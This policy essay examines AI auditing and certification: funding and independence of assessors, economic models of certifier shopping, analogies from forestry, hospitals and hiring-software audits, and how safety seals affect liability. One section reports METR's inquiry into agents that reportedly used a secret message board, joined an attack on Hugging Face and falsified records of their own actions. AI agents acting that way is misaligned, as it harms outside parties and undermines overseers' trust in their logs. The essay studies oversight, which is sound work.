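The case also shows a weakness in the $5 million example. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the risk of such a loss should have made any company careful. But the employees involved were under pressure to meet a deadline and a sales promise, and a crash probably seemed very unlikely to them. Larger penalties may do little if the people making the decision do not take the risk seriously.

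Delegation itself may not have been a mistake. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and barred their managers from interfering with that work. An agency overseeing AI assistants would need similar protections if it relied on developers' staff to run its tests.

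### METR and OpenAI's credits

An outside checker can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, for example, used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and accepted no payment from OpenAI, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

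METR needed the credits because it had about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not have read them all in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but said it could not rule this out.

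Unlike the $50,000 fee in the example, the credits could not become profit for METR. METR is also funded by donations, and it says it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from some of those employees, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

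OpenAI's control over the inquiry is more worrying than its credits. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or what its agents did to its own computers after July 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said this hid nothing important except where the report noted it.

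In a footnote, METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR's main risk was therefore losing access to the next incident, which donations cannot replace.

The report was unflattering to OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had learned to falsify the records of their own actions. When METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts METR and Redwood's analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's own report at 37. None of this suggests that METR hid its main findings to please OpenAI. But readers cannot see the judgment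 calls METR made in the drafts, so they have to trust its claim that those calls did not matter much.

Other assessors can face the same problem as METR. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see its next model. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that US transport crash investigators have. Those investigators have legal powers to demand evidence and do not need to be invited.

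### Pooled money and random assignment

With a common fund, assessors would not be paid directly by the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading AI company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

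If developers paid into a fund that paid the assessors, an assessor could fail a product without losing its income. But if developers could leave the fund whenever they liked, its managers would worry about losing them, as a certifier worries about losing its one big client. A compulsory levy would be safer. The fund would also have to choose the assessors, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, because developers could otherwise still pick the most lenient one.

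Random assignment prevents that kind of shopping and stops the fund's managers from favouring an assessor that the industry likes. It works best when there are many competent assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all doing much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Random assignment among all of them could put an expert in biological weapons in charge of assessing pension advice, so the fund would need separate lists for medicine, law, finance and other subjects. Some of those lists might be very short.

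Neither remedy gives an assessor access to a company's records. The fund could have paid for computing at the normal price, making OpenAI's credits unnecessary, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read the agents' records. Only a law, or a contract that OpenAI could not easily cancel, would have changed that.

Access is much less of a problem for everyday advice, because an assessor can test it on the public product, and rechecks would cost little. A second assessor could repeat a fifth of the questions and have different doctors mark the answers. Doctors often differ, so a disagreement would not always mean that the first assessor had been lenient, but an assessor who usually gave higher marks than the others would stand out.

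Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or businesses that use AI, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, AIUC or UL Solutions, which have an interest in how assessors get paid. Caution is fair, since nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with AI. But that experiment tested central payment, random assignment and rechecks together, and the combination seems a better starting point than any one of them alone. A fund could try it on a small scale by assigning assessors at random to some assistants, letting the developers of others hire their own, and rechecking both groups.

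## Which sets stricter standards, competing certifiers or a regulator?

An assessor assigned at random by a fund may report honestly and still apply an easy standard. In Gujarat, the law set the pollution limits, and the auditors only had to measure against them. AI certifiers often set their own standards for passing, and developers can choose among certifiers.

A standard can be strict in at least three ways. The *threshold* is how well a product must do. An assistant might pass if it misses one emergency in ten, or only if it misses fewer than one in fifty. The *range* is the list of hazards covered, such as missed emergencies, needless hospital trips, bad tax advice and help with poisons. The *rigour* is how thoroughly the checker tests the product. A checker may find fewer faults with a multiple-choice exam than with actors playing confused patients. A mark can be strict in one respect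 and lax in another. UL's hoverboard standard, for example, was demanding about batteries but did not cover falls.

### The most lenient mark that buyers will accept

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) presents an economic model of which certifier a seller will choose. In the model, some certifiers favour sellers more than others, and buyers know which. The seller picks a certifier, which examines the product and approves or rejects it. Buyers then decide whether to adopt the product. A tougher certifier is more likely to reject the product, but its approval is more convincing.

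Suppose that products range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that nobody knows a product's quality before it is tested. The products are free, and the seller earns advertising revenue whenever someone adopts one. Users already have an alternative worth 60, so they adopt a product only if they expect its quality to be at least 60. An unmarked product averages 50, so nobody adopts it.

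If a certifier marks everything above a threshold t, the average marked product is halfway between t and 100:

average quality = (t + 100) / 2

The average value of a marked product reaches 60 when t is 20. A seller chooses the mark with this threshold because it has an 80% chance of passing, compared with 40% if the threshold were 60. Half of the marked products are then worse than the alternative buyers gave up. The gains from the better half exactly offset these losses, so buyers gain nothing on average. With a threshold of 60, the average marked product would be worth 80 and no buyer would lose by adopting one.

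Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write a certifier's aim as the buyers' benefit plus the seller's profit multiplied by a weight, α. In the example, a certifier approves a product if:

(quality − 60) + α × (seller's profit) ≥ 0

Suppose each adoption earns the seller the equivalent of 20 points. A certifier that cares only about buyers (α = 0) sets a threshold of 60. One that weighs buyers and the seller equally (α = 1) sets a threshold of 40, which is what the public should want if it counts the seller's profit. A certifier that counts the seller's profit twice (α = 2) sets a threshold of 20, the one the seller prefers.

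Sellers with a better reputation can get by with an easier mark, or with none:

| Seller | Range of quality | Average without a mark | Lowest threshold that convinces buyers | Share of products that sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted brand | 40 to 100 | 70 | No mark needed | 100% |
| Ordinary seller | 0 to 100 | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| Doubtful newcomer | 0 to 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Buyers accept a trusted brand's products without a test, even though some are worse than the alternative. The companies with the most users may therefore have the least reason to seek a demanding certificate.

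The result changes if the seller can charge for quality. Suppose buyers will pay one dollar for each point by which they expect a product to beat their alternative. If the mark's threshold is 20, the ordinary seller earns nothing, because the average marked product is no better than the alternative. At 40 it can charge $10 and sell 60 of every hundred products, for $600. At 60 it can charge $20 and sell 40, for $800, and at 80 its income falls back to $600. The seller now prefers the threshold that buyers would choose. Chiao and colleagues explain that, in general, a seller who captures the buyers' benefit through the price has an interest in increasing it. A company that offers a free assistant, or one subscription at a flat price, has less reason to care whether the advice is adequate or excellent.

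A regulator does not always do better in Lerner and Tirole's full model, where sellers can also cut prices or make other concessions to win buyers. They conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation does harm when products are attractive.

Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, reach a different result by letting the seller set its price after the test. The seller can then charge much more if it passes a tough test, and can reduce its losses if it fails by lowering the price. It therefore chooses either the toughest test available or the softest. It prefers the toughest when buyers are doubtful and know little about the product, and the softest when they already know a good deal. A start-up selling an unfamiliar medical assistant to sceptical hospitals might therefore want a very hard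 test.

In both models, buyers know how tough each test is. A man with chest pain who sees a badge beside the chat box almost certainly does not know this. If he takes every badge to mean a threshold of 60, the seller has no reason to settle for a certifier with a threshold of 20 and can look for one that passes nearly everything.

Buyers may also not know which certifiers have already rejected a product. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, show when sellers will apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, and then to an easier one if rejected. Researchers do the same when they submit papers to scientific journals. A public register of rejections would make this harder to hide, but it might also discourage companies from applying to the demanding certifier.

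To test the original model, Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and computing. As the model predicted, bodies friendlier to the owners of a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free use of their patents. But the study covered patent rules, not safety thresholds, and could include only bodies that had survived. The pattern was also weaker in fields with few rival bodies, and AI certification currently has few.

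### Two labels for timber

American forest owners can choose between two main sustainability labels. Environmental activists and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the forest industry's national association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Together they cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* called them "very similar in many regards" because both negotiate their rules with a range of interests and rely on accredited outside auditors.

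Their rules are less alike. FSC prohibits owners from converting forest to other uses, with narrow exceptions, while SFI had no specific policy on this. FSC requires owners to survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present, whereas SFI asked for a programme to protect threatened species at known sites. SFI had stricter rules on training workers, using more of each felled tree, and managing how logging looks to the public. Many companies would do these three things anyway, or would benefit if the whole industry did them.

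Competition did not lead FSC and SFI to loosen their rules together. When both labels made large revisions in 2010, their rules stayed the same on 21 of 48 social and environmental issues. On another 18, the label with the more detailed rules, usually FSC, added more requirements than the other did. The two labels did not both cut requirements on any issue, though FSC dropped some on community benefits and land tenure. In 2015, SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land.

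These counts cover only written requirements, so they cannot show which forests are in better condition. They show that a demanding label and an easier one can coexist for years. Competition did not lower FSC's requirements to the industry's level, but it gave forest owners who disliked FSC's rules another label to choose.

Competition among FSC's certifiers is more worrying. FSC sets one standard, but forest managers choose which of several companies checks their compliance, and timber buyers see the same label whichever they choose. The threshold and range are the same for everyone, so only the rigour of the checks can vary. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, studied forests that had an FSC certificate at some time between 2015 and 2019. She found considerable differences in how readily certifiers reported violations, and estimated that managers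 would pay substantially more for a lenient one.

FSC could exclude the most lenient certifiers, but some forests would then leave the scheme. In Isman's simulations, raising the minimum rigour improves certified forests but reduces their number. Forests as a whole benefit up to a point, after which the losses from forests that drop out outweigh the gains.

Raising the threshold can also drive members away. In 2014 FSC began requiring owners to preserve at least 80% of the large undisturbed areas inside certified forests. Isman and her co-authors found that Russian logging concessions containing such areas then became less likely to obtain or keep a certificate than those without them. They found some signs of better conservation in the forests that stayed certified, but no measurable reduction in tree cover loss within the undisturbed areas.

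### Hospitals that can choose their inspector

American hospitals offer a more direct comparison between private certifiers and public inspectors. A hospital must meet federal conditions to receive Medicare payments. It can pay an approved private accreditor to inspect it or have a state agency do so. About three-quarters of hospitals choose an accreditor, usually the Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It covered 4.2 million admissions of people aged 65 or older for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, teaching status and location.

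| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues were making four main comparisons, so they set the cut-off for statistical significance at 0.0125. The difference in medical deaths, with a p-value of 0.03, did not meet that cut-off, but the small difference in medical readmissions did. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

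Pellegrini criticized the study in an American College of Surgeons column, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). He pointed out that 216 of the Joint Commission's hospitals were major teaching hospitals, while the state-inspected group had none. Only four of the state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, compared with 403 of the Joint Commission's. Billing records also do not show how ill patients were on arrival. If big hospitals receive the sickest patients, the comparison is unfair to accreditation, and statistical adjustment can do little to correct this when one group has almost no large hospitals.

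He also calculated that a difference of 0.4 percentage points, applied to more than three million patients, would mean 12,000 fewer deaths, which is a good reason not to call the difference trivial. But the study cannot show that accreditation caused the difference, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 points.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, is more favourable. Fifteen studies found that accreditation improved clinical outcomes, five found no effect, and none found overall harm. But the favourable results on mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of those results came from comparing hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that did not, and a well-run hospital may be better at both following rules and treating patients.

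Competition among accreditors has not produced an obvious decline either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer rival. Their results differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, which were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. The tests did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals.

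These studies are weak evidence on strictness because they measure patient outcomes, not how demanding the inspections were. Lam and colleagues note that inspectors look mainly at a hospital's resources and procedures, so even a very strict inspection might have little effect on deaths. The federal conditions also limit how far an accreditor can lower its standards to win a client. The similar results may therefore be better evidence about regulated competition than about competition alone.

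### Where private standards are ahead of the law

Some private bodies have set stricter standards than governments, or set them sooner. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test that federal rules lacked, in which a car strikes a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. Only three of the first 11 cars were rated acceptable or better, and carmakers began redesigning their vehicles. The institute could embarrass carmakers because its funding came from American car insurers, which benefited from safer cars.

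Public standards can change slowly, as US limits on chemicals in factory air have. The workplace-safety agency, OSHA, took most of its limits from older lists in 1971, including a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten or add more than 350 limits at once. Industry groups challenged many of them as too strict, and unions challenged some as too weak. In 1992 a federal court threw out the whole set because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. The association has meanwhile kept revising its own list.

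An agency's procedures are slow partly because companies have to obey the resulting rules, so they are entitled to evidence and a chance to object. The procedures also give an industry many opportunities to delay or weaken a rule. The hygienists can change a recommended limit more easily because employers are free to ignore it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software shows that a legal duty can amount to little. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. The tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

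The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If software recommends 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audit's required scope is also narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems (2024)* notes that the minimum audit covers race or ethnicity and gender, which leaves out age and disability.

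How rigorous the audit is depends heavily on the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not settle whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found further problems with the reliability of the data and with the measures. Their company sells software for these audits, so it benefits if cities require more audits, but it also has practical experience of making the calculations work.

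Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions (2024)* cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used covered software, so nobody can tell how many were breaking the law. A large employer is unlikely to worry about the penalty for a first violation, which starts at $500 according to *Designing for Ethical AI (2026)*.

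Some private auditors checked more than the city required. The framework for assurance audits added sections on how a company manages its software and assesses its risks. An employer that wanted only to comply could choose a cheaper auditor who just calculated the ratios.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national bodies, to write them. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers, which the Act calls a "presumption of conformity".

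The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that they would slip into 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, including setting up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. After publication, the European Commission must check each standard against the law before the standard creates a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

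In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the task's complexity, requirements that no existing international standard covers, and the need for a very large and diverse committee to agree. Despite that diversity, someone complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, in a case that touched on the committee's transparency and mix of experts. Adding more outsiders would make it harder for industry to dominate the committee, but it would probably slow the work further.

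The delay counts against the EU's choice of method more than against government in general, since private organisations missed the deadline. They also had no competitors, because no other body's standards could give companies the same legal benefit. UL wrote its hoverboard standard in about two months, but that standard covered one product and a hazard that engineers understood. No one could write standards that quickly for AI that may screen job applicants, assess borrowers or sort emergency patients.

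### A public floor with competition above it

One possible compromise is a compulsory public minimum, with private marks for products that do better. California's abandoned two-level standards followed roughly this design.

In the worked example, a legal floor of 60 would remove every product that is worse than the buyers' alternative. A floor of 30 would leave some of those products on sale, but the average product would be worth 65, so buyers would adopt unmarked products and sellers of free products would have no reason to seek a private mark. Buyers would still be better off than with the private mark at 20, but those who thought the law guaranteed 60 would be mistaken. Many of the young investors in the FCA's survey already make a similar mistake about financial information from AI.

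A compulsory minimum standard also avoids the problem Isman found at FSC, because a seller cannot escape it by giving up a label. The seller can still leave the market, as some medical device makers did when Europe tightened its rules, so setting the minimum too high also has drawbacks.

The legal minimum has to specify the test as well as the threshold. Suppose the law said that an assistant may miss no more than 5% of emergencies, but let each certifier design its own test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format of the questions and answers alone can change the failure rate a good deal. Certifiers could therefore compete for clients by designing easier tests while still applying the 5% limit. Competition probably lowers the rigour of tests more easily than other parts of the standard, because neither buyers nor the government can see it without repeating the tests. A regulator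 could recheck a sample of each certifier's work using a secret set of questions.

Competing certifiers are likely to leave out hazards that mainly harm people other than the buyer. A person who wants to make a toxic gas will not pay more for an assistant that refuses to help, and most other customers will hardly notice the difference. Certifiers may still cover such hazards if insurers or large customers fear being sued, but a minimum standard set by a regulator would cover them more reliably.

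Competition can more plausibly raise a standard's thresholds than its other parts, but only if buyers know what a mark means and will pay more for a better product, as a hospital choosing among medical assistants might. Someone asking about chest pain late at night is not comparing certificates, so the minimum standard matters much more to them than any stricter one. Isman's theoretical work on *accreditation*, the licensing of certifiers, supports a similar conclusion. An accrediting body improves matters only if buyers are sophisticated enough to look for its approval or the law makes accreditation compulsory. It also should not be a profit-maximising company.

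## What does a seal do to liability?

Suppose a certifier had granted its seal to the assistant that told the man with chest pain to wait, and he had a heart attack that night. His family could sue the certifier for approving the product, or the developer for the advice. The developer would probably cite the seal in its defence.

### Suing the certifier

In 1966 Zayda Hanberry, a Californian, bought shoes that *Good Housekeeping* had advertised with its "Consumers' Guaranty Seal". She slipped on her kitchen floor, blamed the soles, and sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst, among others. Hearst argued that it had neither made nor sold the shoes and that its seal was only an opinion.

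In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a shoe buyer's claim against Hearst go ahead. Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, and readers would naturally think it had some basis for doing so. If Hearst had not tested the shoes, or had tested them carelessly, the buyer could recover for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. But the court rejected *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The court's reason was that Hearst would then have to pay for one bad pair of shoes even if it had properly examined the design.

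Two years earlier, in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher*, a federal court in Delaware considered a claim against UL, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded and hurt a man. The court refused UL's request to rule in its favour without a trial. It applied a general rule that anyone who performs a service for one party that protects others must take reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger, if they have taken over the first party's duty to those others, or if somebody relies on the service. An injured person may therefore have a claim even if they never noticed the mark, for example because the manufacturer relied on UL's tests instead of doing its own.

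Neither court decided that the certifier had actually been careless. Both decisions only allowed the claims to continue.

Bodies that write standards without checking products have usually faced less risk of liability. In 1999 a federal court in Louisiana dismissed a claim against the National Fire Protection Association, partly because it did not inspect or certify anything. But in 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for blood banks, inspected them, and had opposed an early screening test. The jury had assigned the association 30% of the blame for a patient's HIV infection from a 1984 transfusion. If the authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic writes standards and certifies auditors, lawyers could compare it with either association.

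The family of the man with chest pain would have a harder case than Hanberry did. They would have to show that the seal covered medical advice, that a proper test would have exposed the fault, and that better advice would have saved him. A careful certifier might reasonably pass an assistant that answers 99 of 100 chest-pain questions well. If the man received the one bad answer, the certifier would not be liable under *Hanberry*.

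Financial losses are harder still to recover. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that accountants generally owe no duty of care to investors who rely on their audit of a client. They can be liable for negligent misrepresentation, but only to people they meant to influence. A verifier that puts its badge beside a chat box means to influence users, so it might be more exposed to liability than an accountant whose report goes to a client. California's SB 813 leaves this question to ordinary law.

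Certifiers can also pass the cost of liability back to the maker by contract, as UL does. This protects a certifier only while the maker can pay.

### Victims against TÜV Rheinland

Many victims of the French breast-implant maker PIP sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had no money left. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and claimed €40,000.

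In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice told the German courts that the old medical-device directive did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

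National courts then reached different conclusions, so TÜV Rheinland could owe compensation to a patient in France but not to one in Germany for its checks on the same factory. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In a 2020 case brought by a public health insurer, the same court ruled that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German tort law, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the highest civil court overturned an appeal ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the company had been negligent.

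A notified body that behaved as TÜV Rheinland did would probably be in a weaker legal position now. The 2017 Regulation requires surprise audits and sample tests, so skipping them would breach a clear duty. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance. An AI law could likewise list the checks a verifier must make. If the verifier chooses its own methods, as in California, a court has less to measure its work against.

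### When compliance protects the maker

American courts usually treat a maker's compliance with a safety standard as evidence that it took care, not as a full defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

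The same reasoning applies to a private mark. Industries help write many of the standards they have to meet, and a standard may be old or may not cover the hazard that hurt someone. A jury can hear that a heater passed UL's tests and still decide it was dangerous. Breaking a safety law counts for more than obeying one, because a product that violates a relevant safety statute is normally defective with respect to the risk the statute covers.

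A federal agency's approval can give a maker much more protection from liability, but only if the review was thorough. The Supreme Court made this distinction in two cases against Medtronic, a medical device maker. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the Court had to decide whether an injured patient's lawsuit amounted to such a requirement.

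Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. That kind of review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue because the FDA had mainly checked that the pacemaker resembled older ones and had not set requirements for its design. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, which meant Medtronic could not make changes affecting its safety without permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked his claims. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

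*Lohr* and *Riegel* make some sense together, because a company is protected only when its product has had the kind of review that might have caught the fault. But patients like Riegel may receive nothing if the agency made a mistake. States have occasionally gone further. A 1995 Michigan law protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from nearly all product liability suits, and the legislature repealed it in 2023.

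A general-purpose assistant that is not a medical device gets no such protection. A private seal cannot provide it, because a private body's standard does not override state law. The seal may help the developer in other ways, such as making insurance available, as AIUC-1 did for ElevenLabs.

### How much care does a defence buy?

A safe harbour would give a seal more weight than it normally has in court. Whether that makes people safer depends largely on how many victims would otherwise recover their losses. In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and badly when victims seldom sue or companies cannot pay.

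Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of care for its medical advice. Standard care means passing a fixed set of test questions. High care adds doctors who read samples of real conversations and correct the faults they find. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm to users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
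| Standard | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| High | 25 | 15 | 40 |

High care is best for everyone taken together, because it has the lowest total. The developer, however, looks only at what it must pay itself:

| Rule | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every victim recovers | 100 | 50 | 40 | High |
| Every victim recovers, but standard care is a complete defence | 100 | 10 | 25 | Standard |
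| One victim in ten recovers | 10 | 14 | 26.5 | None |
| One victim in ten recovers, and the law requires standard care | Not allowed | 14 | 26.5 | Standard |

With full liability, the extra 15 spent on high care saves the developer 25 in damages. A complete defence removes that saving, so the developer stops at standard care and users suffer 25 more in harm. If only one victim in ten recovers damages, even standard care costs the developer 10 and saves it only 6. A legal requirement to take standard care then cuts the harm from 100 to 40.

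The same figures show when a defence helps. If a share *p* of victims recover, the developer's costs without a defence are:

no care: 100*p*

standard care: 10 + 40*p*

high care: 25 + 15*p*

The developer takes no care if *p*, the share of victims who recover, is below about 17%, standard care between 17% and 60%, and high care above 60%. With a complete defence, standard care costs a flat 10, so the developer prefers it to no care once *p* passes 10%. The defence therefore improves care when *p* is between 10% and 17%. Between 17% and 60% it leaves care unchanged but takes away the victims' compensation, and above 60% it reduces care from high to standard.

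For ordinary advice, *p* is probably low. A victim's family may never see the chat, and if they do, they have to prove that he would have gone to hospital with better advice. A safe harbour could do some good when *p* is low, but a compulsory standard would do as much and still let victims who can prove their case win compensation.

The example leaves out legal fees and damage to a company's reputation. It also leaves out the possibility that a developer facing heavy liability would make its assistant refuse all medical questions. That would reduce the damages the developer pays, but users would lose good advice as well as bad.

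### How SB 813 lost its shield

The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 offered roughly the complete defence in the example. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certified developer sued over an injury or property damage would have had an *affirmative defence*. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the victim proves everything else, but the defendant has to establish it. The only exception Pillsbury mentioned was for intentional misconduct, so a careless developer could have used the defence.

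The draft's tests also did not match the protection it offered. Certifiers had to plan for serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control, but the defence applied to personal injury in general. A developer might have earned its certificate mainly by showing that its assistant would not help to make a bomb, then used that certificate to defend itself against a lawsuit from a family whose father had received bad advice about his heart.

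The bill stalled in 2025. In October its sponsor, Fathom, said that the type of legal protection would change in the next version (Axios' *Bill spotlight*). Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman defended offering legal protection in return for certification, arguing that certified companies would meet a higher standard than is usual in the industry. This is the best argument for a safe harbour. In the example, if only high care earned the defence, the developer would choose it, because high care would cost 25 with no damages to pay, while standard care under full liability would cost 50. But the argument depends on the certifier keeping the standard high, and competition among certifiers could gradually lower it.

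At some point the defence seems to have been weakened to a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court assumes something unless the other side disproves it. The Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 repeats an estimate that such a presumption might cost the courts about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour day. But its summary of the bill's provisions no longer lists any protection from lawsuits.

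Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, still opposed the bill. TechNet also opposed it, saying the framework "lacks clear incentives". Its objection was reasonable, because a developer would now pay for an audit and get little more than a good reputation in return.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, by June the bill stated that failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself make anyone liable. The signed law, which GovBuddy reproduces, keeps a similar clause and adds one about audits. If someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor has checked the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

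This is close to the ordinary American rule on compliance, so the clause may change little. The wording is odd, though, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant even if the audit went badly. A developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, but the victim's lawyer could also cite it if it warned about weak medical advice and the developer released the assistant anyway. A developer that fears this has a reason to ask for a narrow audit or none at all.

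Even if an audit is not conclusive evidence, it can reduce a developer's care if juries give it too much weight. Suppose every victim in the example would normally recover, but half lose once the jury hears about an audit. Standard care then costs the developer 30 and high care 32.5, so the developer chooses standard care, as it would with a complete defence. If only a fifth of victims lose, the costs are 42 and 37, and the developer chooses high care. Judges could limit the problem by making sure jurors learn what the auditor tested.

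Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in 2026, offers a different incentive. The state's consumer-protection department is to run a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, which also promoted this law. The phrase seems to mean that a judge or jury may weigh a pass in the company's favour, but that a pass would not fully protect it. Unlike under California's clause, companies must pass to get the benefit. Connecticut is also to set the safety goals itself, so a court would have some idea of what a pass means. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and advise on whether to make it permanent. They could learn a lot by asking whether verified companies changed their products or got the protection without doing so.

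### Europe's new liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and it covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

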